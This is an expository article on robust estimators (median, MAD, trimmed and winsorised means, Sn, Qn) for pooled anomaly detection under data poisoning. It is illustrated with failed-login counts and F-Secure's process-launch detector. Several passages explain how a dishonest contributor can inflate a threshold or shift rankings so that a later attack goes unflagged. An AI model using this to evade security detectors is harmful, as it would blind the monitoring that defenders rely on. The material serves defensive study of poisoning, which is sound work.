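# Robust anomaly detection under data poisoning: median and trimmed estimators and their cost in sensitivity

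## Pooled data, poisoning and robust estimators

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that differ from most others in a data set, such as a login at an odd hour, a sensor reading far outside its usual range, or a program starting another program it has never started before. Security and monitoring products rely on it because it needs no catalogue of known attacks. The security company F-Secure explains in an account of its own methods that a detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, so it can pick up an attack nobody has seen before. This reliance on examples is also a weakness, because whoever supplies them has some influence over what the detector treats as normal. A supplier with a great deal of data, or with bad intentions, can make a rare event look common.

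Since the 1960s, statisticians have systematically studied how corrupted values influence estimates. Robust estimators, such as the median and the trimmed mean, summarise data so that a limited share of corrupted values can shift the result only by a limited amount. The drawback for anomaly detection is that these estimators work by ignoring or shrinking unusual values, and the signals a detector is meant to find are also unusual.

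### Detectors that count

The simplest detectors count how often each event occurs over some period, treat frequent events as normal and raise an alarm at rare ones. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes a widely used family of these detectors. The detector scores each event by how common it is, builds the distribution of those scores over the training data, and places thresholds where the distribution thins out. A new event raises an alarm if its score falls in the thin part of the distribution, and the lower the score, the more severe the alarm.

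Rarity is an imperfect sign of danger. Some attacks consist of common events, and many rare events are harmless, such as a software installer that runs once a year. Two numbers therefore describe how well a detector performs: its sensitivity, which is the share of genuine anomalies it flags, and its number of false alarms, which are flags on normal events. A detector that flags 80 of 100 real intrusions has a sensitivity of 80%. False alarms matter so much in this field because normal events greatly outnumber attacks. If a network produces a million harmless events a day and the detector flags one in a thousand of them, the security staff have a thousand false alarms to read each day. A stricter threshold reduces that number but usually lowers sensitivity too.

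### Why operators pool data, and who supplies it

One computer sees too little to establish what is rare. An accounting program that runs once a quarter looks anomalous on a single machine and quite ordinary across a thousand of them. Operators therefore pool data from many contributors, which may be computers, customers or sensors. In the plainest scheme, contributor i reports a count cᵢ(e) for event e, and the operator adds the reports up:

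N(e) = c₁(e) + c₂(e) + … + cₙ(e)

The sum N(e) is the pooled count, and a contributor with a non-zero count for e is a reporter of that event. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a detector on data from several contributors. Under data aggregation, contributors send their data to a central party, which trains the detector. Under federated learning, each contributor trains a local model on its own data and sends only that model to the central party, which merges the local models. Federated learning saves bandwidth and keeps raw data private. For a detector that counts events, however, the two methods are similar, because the local model can be little more than a table of counts.

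A plain sum gives every record the same weight, and so gives large contributors more weight than small ones. The differences in size can be very large even without an attacker. *Detecting traffic anomalies at scale*, by Nurkiewicz, an engineer at monday.com, describes work-management software whose customers all share servers. Occasionally, a single user among millions generated 20–30% of the load on the whole system. Load depends on how heavy the operations are as well as how many there are, so this figure is not exactly a share of records. Some of these users were likely malicious, scraping data or trying to overload the service. But the same pattern could come from a bug, such as a missing database index or an endless loop, or from a customer's legitimate batch job that nobody had slowed down. In the process-launch data that Kirichenko and colleagues studied, one computer sent about a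 quarter of all events, which they considered normal.

monday.com's response also shows how awkward it is to act on size alone. Its engineers wrote rules that search almost 10 billion messages a day for users with excessive traffic, usually find them within 10 to 15 seconds, and block them for a few minutes. Because blocking an honest customer was the outcome they feared most, they set the thresholds high and first ran the rules in a mode that only notified the staff. Nurkiewicz concedes the price of that caution: the bans tend to come when the user has already done a lot of damage.

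### Records, contributors and volume

Corruption can affect a single record, a whole contributor, or a share of the total volume, and these are easy to confuse. Suppose nine honest contributors send 100 records each and a dishonest tenth sends 900. Only one contributor in ten is corrupt, but so are half of the 1,800 records. If instead everyone is honest but a software fault garbles one record at each contributor, every contributor has a corrupted record, yet only about 0.6% of the total volume is wrong.

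So a claim that a method "tolerates 40% corruption" is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether the 40% refers to contributors or records. In this example, a median across contributors gives the giant one value out of ten, while a statistic that treats each of the 1,800 records as a separate value gives it half. Counting by contributor may still be vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which an attacker takes over several machines or registers fake ones. Kirichenko and colleagues expect a skilled adversary to do this, and they recommend strong authentication of contributors to make each additional identity harder to obtain.

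### Deliberate poisoning and honest error

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It uses the term "model poisoning" only for attacks on the model's parameters, for instance through a malicious local model in federated learning. If the local model is a table of counts, a false count fits both definitions.

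The attacker's goal matters more here than the route. In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker wants to change the detector's verdict on a few chosen cases. The attacker needs one event to look common and has good reason to leave the rest of the detector alone. In *availability poisoning*, the attacker wants to make the detector so unreliable that its owner stops using it. In NIST's example, an attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail. A spam filter that trains on those messages starts to block legitimate mail as well, and its false alarms rise.

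Poisoning that makes a detector worse at everything usually shows up in routine measures of accuracy, as NIST points out, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. Some attacks are difficult to classify. NIST classifies an attack that makes detectors in industrial plants miss later sabotage as an availability attack. However, *Can’t Boil This Frog* (2020) describes poisoning of such detectors as hiding a chosen attack while preserving the detector's behaviour on all other inputs, which sounds much more like targeted poisoning.

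Contamination can happen by accident, such as when somebody misplaces a decimal point, a sensor sticks, or one customer's script runs all night. A wrong value has the same effect on an estimate whether it came from malice or carelessness. But accidental errors are not targeted at the detector, and many are large enough to notice. An attacker who understands the detector can choose the smallest change that achieves the goal, and can try again after the next retraining.

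### Six summaries of the same five numbers

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example that works for all the basic estimators. Someone measures a length five times and gets 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Then a misplaced decimal point turns 6.31 into 63.1. The table gives six summaries before and after the error. Rousseeuw and Hubert report the mean, the median and the standard deviation; the other rows can be calculated from the same measurements.

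| Summary | How to compute it | Correct data | With 63.1 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the values, divide by how many there are | 6.29 | 17.65 | 0 |
| Median | Sort the values, take the middle one | 6.28 | 6.28 | one half |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the smallest and the largest value, average the rest | 6.287 | 6.297 | the share trimmed at each end |
| Winsorised mean | Pull the smallest and the largest value in to their nearest neighbours, then average all five | 6.288 | 6.300 | the share pulled in at each end |
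| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean, by way of squared distances | 0.035 | 25.41 | 0 |
| Median absolute deviation (MAD) | Median distance from the median | 0.03 | 0.03 | one half |

The mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the winsorised mean estimate the centre of the data, and the standard deviation and the MAD estimate their spread. Many authors, including Rousseeuw and Hubert, multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it agrees with the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. In the example, this changes the MAD from 0.03 to 0.044.

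Trimming and winsorising are more alike than they look. The statistician John Tukey proposed winsorising, and named it after his colleague Charlie Winsor, because he disliked throwing values away and wanted only to reduce their influence. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics*, notes that trimming later turned out to do exactly what winsorising was supposed to do. The table suggests why. With the correct data, the trimmed mean drops 6.34 as the largest value. After the slip, it drops 63.1 instead and lets 6.34 back into the average. The estimate rises by a hundredth because the bad value has used up one of the discarded places, and it would rise by the same amount if the slip had produced 63,100.

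### Breakdown point and efficiency

The last column of the table gives the breakdown point, the standard measure of protection. It is the smallest share of the values that an adversary must corrupt to move the estimate as far as they like. *Breakdown and Groups* defines it for a finite sample as k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n values that must be replaced with arbitrary ones for the estimate to move without limit. For the mean, k is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which shrinks to 0 as the sample grows. A mean that trims 10% of the values at each end breaks down when slightly more than 10% are corrupted. The median breaks down only when about half are corrupted. No sensible estimator can do better, because beyond that point the corrupted values are the majority and nothing in the data identifies them as corrupted.

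The breakdown point is a worst-case measure, and it covers only whether an estimate can be moved without limit. If someone replaces the fourth of the five lengths with any number, the median stays between 6.27 and 6.28. If they can choose two measurements to replace, they can move the median anywhere from 6.25 to 6.34, the whole range of the honest values, and by definition it has still not broken down. That range is trivial for repeated measurements of one length, but it may not be for counts from contributors whose honest volumes differ a thousandfold. An attacker who wants to hide an event only has to push the estimate across the alarm threshold, not to infinity.

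Robust estimators such as the median and the MAD are less precise than standard ones when the data are clean and normally distributed. Statistical efficiency measures how much information an estimator extracts from clean data, compared with the best available estimator. On normally distributed data, the median has an efficiency of about 0.64 as an estimate of the centre. The MAD's efficiency is only about 0.37, so it needs about 100 clean values to estimate spread as precisely as the standard deviation does from 37. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), which presents a recent detector based on the median and the MAD, accepts the MAD's low efficiency and recalibrates the detector's threshold to compensate. Lower efficiency makes the estimate of what is normal noisier, but the effect on sensitivity, meaning how many more anomalies are missed, depends on the detector and its threshold.

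Opinions differ on how much efficiency to give up for robustness. Tukey held that users should regard all efficiencies between 90 and 100% as nearly the same, and that only people who design estimators should worry about another half a percent. Huber writes that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50% is "just as foolish" as uncritically using procedures that break down below 5%.

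In 1960 Tukey showed how badly some standard methods perform when the data depart slightly from the normal distribution. He used a contaminated distribution, in which most values come from one source and a small share from another. He worried about contamination too mild for anyone to notice, since he expected people to catch the gross kind. Stigler (2010) describes how Peter Huber took up the problem during a fellowship at Berkeley in 1962–63. Huber's 1964 paper treated it as a game in which Nature picks the worst contamination within a permitted share and the statistician picks the estimator. The solution behaves like a mean for values near the centre but limits the influence of distant ones. Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis introduced the breakdown point. *The main contributions of robust statistics to statistical science* (Ronchetti, 2020) explains that Hampel's influence function describes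 how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of contamination at one place. *The Breakdown Point*, by Davies and Gather, attributes the simpler definition for finite samples to David Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

Much of this theory assumes that the honest values are independent draws from a single distribution. That assumption suits five measurements of a length, but not a pool whose contributors differ. A programmer's computer and a receptionist's produce different events in different quantities, and neither is faulty. When data are *non-i.i.d.* (not independent and identically distributed) in this way, an unusual contribution is much weaker evidence that something is wrong.

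### Masking and swamping

An outlier can distort the mean and standard deviation enough to escape detection, an effect called masking. A common rule divides each value's distance from the mean by the standard deviation and flags the value if the result exceeds 2.5. Applied to the five lengths with the slip, the rule gives 63.1 a score of only 1.79 and flags nothing, because the bad value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. Masking is unavoidable under this rule in so small a sample, because with n values no score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.79 for n = 5. The rule needs at least nine values before it can flag any. Using the median and the rescaled MAD in place of the mean and the standard deviation, Rousseeuw and Hubert obtain a score of 1,277.5 for the same value.

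Larger samples do not remove the problem when several outliers are clustered. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot body weight against brain weight for 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs with huge bodies and small brains. The dinosaurs stretch the classical estimate of spread so far towards themselves that they fall near the edge of the normal region, while a robust estimate identifies all three as outliers. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) makes much the same argument for using the median and the MAD to monitor cloud services, because a single anomaly can distort a mean by any amount.

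Swamping is the reverse failure, in which outliers make normal values look anomalous. Suppose the rule for the five lengths flagged anything more than a fixed 1 unit from the mean. After the slip, the mean is 17.65 and all four correct measurements lie more than 11 units below it, so the rule flags them all. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a paper on insurance claims, attributes both masking and swamping to the effect of outliers on the detection technique itself.

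A robust estimator guards against these two failures but not against every false alarm. Tukey's boxplot, for example, marks values that lie too far outside the middle half of the data, and its limits assume that the data spread equally in both directions. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that it typically flags many regular points when the data are skewed. Event counts are often very skewed, with many small values and a few huge ones.

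In all of these examples, the outlier stays in the data set. The robust estimator defines what is normal, and the rule then compares every value with that estimate, including the values the estimator ignored. This makes outliers such as the dinosaurs easier to find. In robust aggregation, the operator instead takes a median or trimmed mean across contributors for each event, and the result replaces the pooled count inside the detector. Anything the estimator ignores never reaches the detector, and if fewer than half of the contributors report an event, its median count is zero, even if every report is honest. The main alternative, contributor screening, rejects whole contributions that look suspect and adds up the rest. It keeps all the counts from the contributors it admits, but suspect contributors are hard to identify from the data alone when contributors are as unequal as monday.com's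 users.

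## A worked example with one alarm threshold

Ten computers in an office each report how many failed logins they recorded during one day. The counts, invented for this example, are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 400. The operator wants to use them to set a single alarm threshold, and security staff will visit any computer whose count exceeds it, on that day or later. The next day someone tries to guess passwords on one of the nine computers with low counts, which then reports 60. A good threshold would catch both the 400 and the 60. The counting detectors described so far look for rare events, while this one looks for high counts, but one contributor can spoil either kind by changing what looks ordinary.

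A common rule puts the threshold three standard deviations above the mean. The ten counts add up to 441, so the mean is 44.1. The standard deviation, with n − 1 in the denominator, is 125.06, and the threshold is 44.1 + 3 × 125.06, or about 419. Neither 400 nor 60 exceeds it. Without the tenth computer, the mean would have been 4.56, the standard deviation 1.67 and the threshold 9.6, so that computer's single report raised the threshold more than fortyfold.

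We now replace the mean and the standard deviation with the median and the MAD. The fifth and sixth counts are both 5, so the median is 5. The distances from 5, in order of size, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 395. The MAD is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth distances, 1.5, and multiplying it by the usual factor of 1.4826 gives 2.22. The threshold is therefore 5 + 3 × 2.22, or about 11.7. Both 400 and 60 exceed it, and none of the other nine counts does. The threshold would be the same if the tenth computer had reported four million failed logins.

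A trimmed mean also protects the estimate of the centre. Dropping the 2 and the 400 leaves eight counts with a mean of 4.875. The threshold also needs a measure of spread. The standard deviation of the eight remaining counts, 1.46, is too low because trimming removes genuine extremes along with poisoned ones, so an operator who trims has to scale it back up.

### Why 400 cannot stand out among ten values

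A threshold of three sample standard deviations can never flag the tenth computer, however large its number is. In a sample of n values, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean, and for ten values that limit is 2.85. The same limit kept the misplaced decimal point among the five lengths from being flagged.

The proof rests on the fact that deviations from the mean add up to zero. If one value lies a distance D above the mean, the deviations of the other n − 1 values must add up to −D. The squares of those deviations are smallest when the values share the total equally, each with a deviation of −D/(n − 1), and the squares then add up to D²/(n − 1). All n squared deviations together therefore come to at least

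D² + D²/(n − 1) = D² × n/(n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 gives the sample variance s², which is at least D² × n/(n − 1)², so D/s is at most (n − 1)/√n. The 400 in the example lies 2.8458 standard deviations from the mean, just below the limit of 2.8460 for ten computers. With eleven computers the limit rises to 3.02, and a large enough outlier could just cross the threshold.

The limit applies only to values inside the sample. The 60 arrives a day later and goes undetected because the tenth computer has pushed the threshold to 419. When one report v is far larger than the other nine, the mean is roughly v/10 and the standard deviation roughly v/√10, so the threshold is about 1.05v. An attacker who controls that computer can hide its report and any value up to 5% larger. To hide 60 failed logins tomorrow, the attacker needs to report only 58 today, which puts the threshold at 60.8. With the median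 and the MAD, the same report leaves the threshold at 11.7.

### Baseline and monitored value

The rule that works uses the median and the MAD only to set the *baseline* for judging each computer's raw count. This removes masking and so can raise sensitivity. But sensitivity can fall if an operator also applies a median to the *monitored value*, the quantity that the detector compares with the threshold.

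Suppose the operator watches one number a day for the whole office, the median of the ten counts. On the third day the tenth computer is back to an ordinary 5, and an attack makes the three computers that first reported 6, 6 and 7 report 60 each. The counts are now 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 60, 60 and 60, and the median is still 5. If the attack had hit the three quietest computers instead, the median would have risen only to 6. If it had hit the four busiest computers, the median would still be 5, but hitting the five busiest would have raised it to 32.5.

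The mean of the same ten counts is 20.7, which clearly shows the rise. Whether a trimmed mean exceeds the threshold of 11.7 depends on how much the operator trims. Dropping one value at each end gives 18.1, which still reveals the attack, but dropping three at each end gives 4.75, which hides it. A median across ten contributors resists up to four contributors that send false counts, but it can also miss real attacks on up to four contributors, because the calculation cannot distinguish a false 60 from a true one. Comparing each raw count with the threshold would have raised three alarms.

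This distinction arose in factory quality control decades before anyone pooled data from computers. A control chart plots small samples of measurements from a production line and signals when one falls outside its control limits. Engineers compute the limits from past data in phase I and monitor new samples in phase II. Langenberg and Iglewicz used trimmed means in the formulas for the limits and found that this gave tighter limits when the past data contained out-of-control observations. They corrected for the trimming with a constant multiplier from a table. Ng (2021) recounts that Rocke recommended in 1989 computing the limits robustly but plotting non-robust statistics, so that outliers would show.

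There is also a case for making the monitored value robust. In *Monitoring Industrial Processes with Robust Control Charts*, Figueiredo and Gomes (2009) studied charts that plot a robust statistic and also use robustly set limits. They were concerned about false alarms because real measurements are seldom exactly normal, and an ordinary chart may then signal far too often, or far too rarely, while the process is still on target. Instead of the sample mean, they plotted the "total median", a weighted average of the sorted values. With ten values, the middle two get a weight of 0.234 each and the two at the ends get 0.001 each.

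For the first day's failed logins, the total median is about 5.3, while the mean is 44.1. The total median's resistance to outliers suits a factory manager checking whether a machine has drifted, because one odd item is weak evidence about the machine. A security team needs to notice outliers, since one odd computer may be the whole attack. The total median also doesn't fully protect against false reports. It still gives an extreme value a weight of 0.001, so a false report of four million would move the result by thousands.

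An operator can also use robust estimates only to clean the baseline data. Schoonhoven and Does (2013), in *A robust Xbar control chart*, worked this out for 50 or 100 past samples of five or nine measurements each:

1. They measured the spread of each sample by its interquartile range, the distance between its lower and upper quartile, and averaged these ranges after trimming 20% at each end.
2. From that average they set provisional limits and discarded every sample whose spread fell outside them.
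3. Within the remaining samples, they discarded single measurements more than three estimated standard deviations from the sample's centre.
4. They averaged the ordinary standard deviations of whatever was left.

The procedure handles disturbances that affect a whole sample separately from those that affect scattered measurements, a distinction much like that between a corrupt contributor and a corrupt record. A single outlier barely changes a sample's interquartile range, so the second step keeps the sample and the third removes only the outlier. The robust estimate's low efficiency does little harm because the estimate is used only to choose the data. In simulations, the method was efficient on clean normal data and performed substantially better than standard methods when the phase I data contained disturbances.

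The same idea works on the ten computers. The count of 400 is above the threshold of 11.7, so it is removed, and the mean and standard deviation of the other nine counts give a new threshold of 9.6. A later count of 10 or 11 would then raise an alarm, which it would not have done with the threshold at 11.7.

### How far a robust threshold can still move

The median and the MAD limited the damage but did not eliminate it. On the nine honest counts alone, the median is 5, the MAD is 1 and the threshold is 9.4. The tenth report raised the threshold to 11.7. The next table adds more dishonest computers, each reporting 400 in place of the highest honest count still in the pool. The trimmed mean column shows a centre, and the other two show thresholds.

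| Computers reporting 400 | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | Median + 3 scaled MADs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 584 | 54.0 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 697 | 103.3 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 776 | 152.5 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 829 | 201.9 | 1,081 |

The trimmed mean fails when there are two dishonest computers, because the operator has allowed for only one at each end. The median and the MAD work with up to four but fail completely with five, when their threshold is even higher than the one from the mean and the standard deviation.

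For a large pool there is an exact formula. Suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution, and a share e of all values is dishonest and lies far above the honest ones. Half of all values must lie below the median. Only honest values lie there, and they make up a share 1 − e of the pool. Let m be the distance from the honest centre to the new median, in honest standard deviations, and let Φ(m) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below m. Then

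(1 − e) × Φ(m) = 1/2, so m = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − e)))

With 10% contamination, the median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations, and with 25% it shifts by 0.43. As the contaminated fraction e approaches one half, which is the median's breakdown point, the shift grows without limit.

The MAD also grows, which harms the detector more than the shift in the median does because the rule multiplies the MAD by three. Half of all values lie within the unscaled MAD, d, of the shifted median, so (1 − e) × [Φ(m + d) − Φ(m − d)] = 1/2. The table below lists the solutions to both equations. Its last column gives the sensitivity to anomalies whose mean is four honest standard deviations above the honest centre and which vary as much as honest values do.

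| Dishonest share | Shift of the median | Scaled MAD | Threshold | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.14 | 3.57 | 66% |
| 25% | 0.43 | 1.57 | 5.14 | 13% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 2.88 | 9.61 | almost 0% |

A breakdown point of one half therefore doesn't ensure sensitive detection. At 25% contamination, both estimates are far from breaking down, but the detector misses most of these anomalies. It still easily catches much larger ones, such as the 60. With the mean and standard deviation, an attacker who controls even 10% of a large pool can raise the threshold as high as they like and reduce sensitivity to zero. An operator who expects contamination could multiply the MAD by less than three, but would then get more false alarms if the data were clean.

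### The price on honest data

The median and the MAD are less efficient than the mean and the standard deviation, at 64% and 37% on normal data, so a threshold based on them varies more from sample to sample. With ten honest normal values, large-sample formulas give a standard error of about 0.74 standard deviations for the mean plus three standard deviations, and about 1.17 for the median plus three scaled MADs. These formulas are rough for so few values.

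An operator who aims for a threshold of three standard deviations expects about one honest count in 740 to exceed it. If the robust threshold is one standard error too low, at about 1.8, roughly one honest count in 29 exceeds it. If it is one standard error too high, at about 4.2, sensitivity to the anomalies in the last table falls from 84% to about 43%. Either error can occur without an attacker. With a hundred contributors instead of ten, both standard errors shrink by a factor of about three, to 0.23 and 0.37.

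Ordinary estimators also need plenty of data. Quesenberry, cited by Schoonhoven and Does, concluded that estimated control limits behave like known limits only if phase I contains at least 400/(n − 1) samples of size n. For samples of five, that means 100 samples, or 500 measurements. An estimator that extracts less information from each measurement needs more measurements.

The robust rule also flags computers that have many failed logins for harmless reasons. Suppose the tenth computer runs a nightly backup with an outdated password, and so records 400 failed logins every day without any attack. The rule flags it every day. If 1% of a company's 10,000 computers were like this one, the security staff would receive 100 false alarms a day. The operator can exempt such computers, but then the rule won't flag an attacker who takes one over. Comparing each computer with its own past avoids the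 daily alarm, but an attacker who controls the computer can then poison the data that sets its baseline.

Skewed counts produce false alarms even when no single count is extremely large. The factor of 1.4826 and the multiplier of three both assume a normal distribution. If honest counts instead follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and the tail is long, the median is 0.69 times the mean and the scaled MAD is 0.71 times the mean. The robust threshold is then 2.83 times the mean, and 5.9% of honest contributors exceed it. The ordinary rule would put the threshold at four times the mean, which only 1.8% exceed, so the robust rule gives more than three times as many false alarms.

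The MAD fails when more than half of the values are the same. Suppose seven of the ten computers report no failed logins and the other three report 1, 2 and 60. The median is 0 and more than half of the distances from it are 0, so the MAD is also 0. The threshold is then 0, so the rule raises an alarm for one mistyped password just as it would for an attack. A detector that divides by the MAD to obtain a score would divide by zero. The ordinary rule also fails here, because its threshold is 62.9 and it misses the 60.

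This problem is common with sparse event counts, where most contributors report zero. An operator can set a minimum spread, such as one failed login, which here would put the threshold at 3 and flag only the 60. The minimum then reflects the operator's judgement of how much variation is harmless, because the data no longer provide an estimate.

For data with fewer ties, two estimators of spread, Sn and Qn, offer a better compromise than the MAD. Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed them in *Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (1993). To compute Sn, one takes the median distance from each value to all the others, then the median of those medians, and multiplies by 1.1926. Qn uses roughly the lower quartile of the distances between all pairs of values. Both have a breakdown point of about one half, like the MAD, but are more efficient on normal data. Qn's efficiency is about 82%,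 and Sn's is about 58% according to *SN Scale*, a page in NIST's manual for the statistics program Dataplot.

Sn and Qn also measure distances between values rather than distances from a centre, so, unlike the MAD, they do not rely on the data being spread equally in both directions. In the example, Sn puts the threshold between 11.3 and 12.2, depending on how the software takes the median of an even number of values. On unpoisoned data, Sn and Qn give steadier thresholds than the MAD. Neither estimator alone corrects the false-alarm rate on skewed counts, because the multiplier of three still comes from the normal distribution. Sparse counts also remain a problem, since both estimators are zero when more than half of the values are identical.

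### What the theory guarantees

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust Multivariate Mean Estimation*, proved a bound on the error of a variant of the trimmed mean. Their adversary sees all the data, knows the method in advance and may change a share η of the N values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate then satisfies

|estimate − μ| ≤ c × σ × (√η + √(log(1/δ)/N))

where μ is the true mean, σ is the standard deviation of the honest distribution and c is a fixed constant. The term with √η is the price of corruption, and the other term is ordinary sampling error. The bound holds for every distribution with a finite variance. Apart from the constant, no other estimator can improve on it across that whole class.

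Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator splits the data into two halves and uses one half to set a lower and an upper cut-off. In the other half, it replaces any value beyond a cut-off with that cut-off, then averages the result. They call this a trimmed mean, although it is closer to winsorising. It also helps when no data has been poisoned, because long-tailed distributions produce extreme values by themselves. For a 1% chance of failure, the plain mean can guarantee an error proportional to 10/√N, and the best robust estimators can guarantee one proportional to about 2.3/√N, ignoring constants.

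The argument that an error of √η is unavoidable matters for anomaly detection because it concerns the rare large values that a detector is meant to find. Suppose a quantity is nearly always zero but very occasionally takes a large positive or negative value. An adversary who can alter a share η of the data can replace all the large positive values with zeros. The result looks exactly like an honest sample from a distribution that never produces large positive values, so no calculation on these data can reveal the change. If the honest data have lighter tails, as in a normal distribution, rare values contribute less to the mean and the unavoidable error falls to roughly η√log(1/η).

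Lugosi and Mendelson make the usual assumption that the values are drawn independently from one distribution, so the theorem does not cover an office in which one computer accurately records 400 failed logins and the others record five. The user must also choose δ beforehand and know an upper limit on the share of corrupt values.

The theorem also does not cover small pools. The estimator cuts off a share of 8η + 12 × log(4/δ)/N at each end, where N is the size of each half of the data. That share must be below one half, or the lower cut-off would be above the upper one. If one computer in ten is corrupt, 8η alone is 0.8, which is over the limit. With no corruption and a 5% chance of failure, the formula still requires more than 210 values across both halves. The constants 8 and 12 come from the proof, and a trimmed mean may do well on far smaller samples, as it did with the failed logins.

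*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimator's "empirical sensitivity" as the largest possible difference between its estimate on corrupted data and its estimate on the clean data. This is different from a detector's sensitivity, which is the share of anomalies it flags. In the example, changing any one of the ten reports can move the median from 5 by at most 0.5, which is its empirical sensitivity to one changed report. There is no limit to how far one changed report can move the mean. Low empirical sensitivity is useful in a baseline, but it is also why the monitored median stayed at 5 while an attack hit three computers.

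Under the usual theory of robustness, changing one of n normally distributed values could move the median by an amount of order 1/√n. Iverson and colleagues show that the true order is 1/n. With 10,000 values, ignoring constants, the shift is a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation rather than a hundredth.

Iverson and colleagues also prove that stability has a limit. Suppose each of n contributors supplies d numbers instead of one, and an estimator of the mean is as accurate on clean data as any can be. Then an adversary who changes a share η of the contributions can move the estimate by at least the order of η + √(ηd/n). With 1,000 contributors, 10,000 numbers from each and 1% of contributors corrupt, η is 0.01 and the other term is about 0.32. The larger term appears even without an adversary, when fresh honest contributions replace the old ones at random. Iverson and colleagues describe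 an estimator that comes close to this limit, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Their proof also assumes normally distributed data in which all d numbers are independent and vary equally, and tables of event counts fit that assumption poorly.

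## How one computer can dominate pooled process-launch counts

F-Secure's Process Launch Distribution (PLD) detector learns from a pooled table of event counts and flags a program that starts another program it rarely starts. F-Secure's researchers used it as a test case in SHERPA, an EU-funded project on how AI and big data affect ethics and human rights. Kirichenko and Marchal (2020) studied ways to poison it in *D3.5 Technical Options and Interventions (Interim report)*, and the article by Kirichenko and colleagues summarises their results. A month later, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) studied defences in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*.

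Programs on a computer constantly start other programs, as when a web browser (the parent) opens a PDF reader (the child). Past attacks suggest that the most reliable warning sign is a common parent starting a common child that it rarely starts. Microsoft Word starts many programs, and many programs start the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever starts the command prompt. When it does, someone has probably opened a malicious document from a targeted email. A launch involving a rare program is much weaker evidence, because it may only be an update or an installer.

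### How the detector scores a launch

PLD divides the pair's share of all launches by the product of the parent's share and the child's share. Marchal and colleagues give the full formula, which in the notation used here is

score(A, B) = [(N(A,B) + α₁) / (T + β₁)] ÷ [(P(A) + α₂) / (T + β₂) × (C(B) + α₃) / (T + β₃)]

N(A,B) is the pooled number of times program A started program B. P(A) is the number of launches with A as the parent, C(B) is the number with B as the child, and T is the total number of launches. α and β are smoothing constants that guard against extreme values when counts are tiny. Without them, the score simplifies to N(A,B) × T / (P(A) × C(B)).

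A score of 1 means the pair is as common as it would be if parent and child processes were paired at random, and a score of 0.01 means it is a hundred times rarer than that. The table applies the simplified formula to an invented pool of a million launches.

| Launch | Pair count | Parent's launches | Child's launches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word starts the command prompt | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.01 |
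| The Windows desktop starts the command prompt | 12,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 6 |
| An updater starts its own helper program | 3 | 3 | 3 | 333,333 |

The updater and its helper ran only three times, almost as rarely as the suspicious Word launch, but the pair gets a very high score because neither program ever runs with anything else. A detector that used only the pair count would treat the two launches almost the same.

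Kirichenko and colleagues derive the score from pointwise mutual information, which measures association as the logarithm of the same ratio. PLD omits the logarithm, so its scores stay positive. This doesn't change which launches look anomalous, because a logarithm preserves the order of the scores and the detector sets its thresholds by rank.

### From scores to anomaly categories

To set the thresholds, PLD sorts all the launches in the pooled data by score. The thresholds mark off the lowest-scoring 10% of launches, the lowest 1%, the lowest 0.1%, and so on, and the bands between them are the anomaly categories. PLD sorts launches rather than distinct pairs, so a pair that occurred 5,000 times takes up 5,000 places in the ranking.

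The article numbers the categories 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, while the report on defences numbers them 1 to 10. In both, a higher number means a more suspicious launch. The last column of the next table applies the percentages to the article's data, in which 247 computers recorded 22,478,835 launches in 24 hours.

| Place in the ranking, from the lowest score | Category in the article | Category in the report on defences | Launches in the band |
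|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 1 | 1 | 20.2 million |
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 2 | 2.0 million |
| 0.1% to 1% | 20 | 3 | 202,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 30 | 4 | 20,200 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 40 | 5 | 2,020 |
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 50 | 6 | 202 |

Marchal and colleagues added two categories to tell very small scores apart. Their two most suspicious categories cover less than a hundred-millionth of all launches, or less than one launch in a pool of 22 million.

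Security staff could realistically investigate the launches in categories 50 and above, which number about 225 a day, or slightly fewer than one per computer. They could not read an alarm for each of the roughly 2.2 million launches a day that fall outside category 1. Moving an attack from category 50 to category 30 takes it off a list of about 225 launches and puts it in a band of about 20,000.

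### A quarter of the volume from one computer

The 22,478,835 launches came from 41,975 distinct pairs of programs. Computers reported an average of 91,007 launches each, but one reported 5,610,402, which is 25% of the total. The other 246 averaged 68,571 each, so this computer contributed as much to the pooled counts as 82 of them. It started about 65 programs every second, while the others averaged less than one each.

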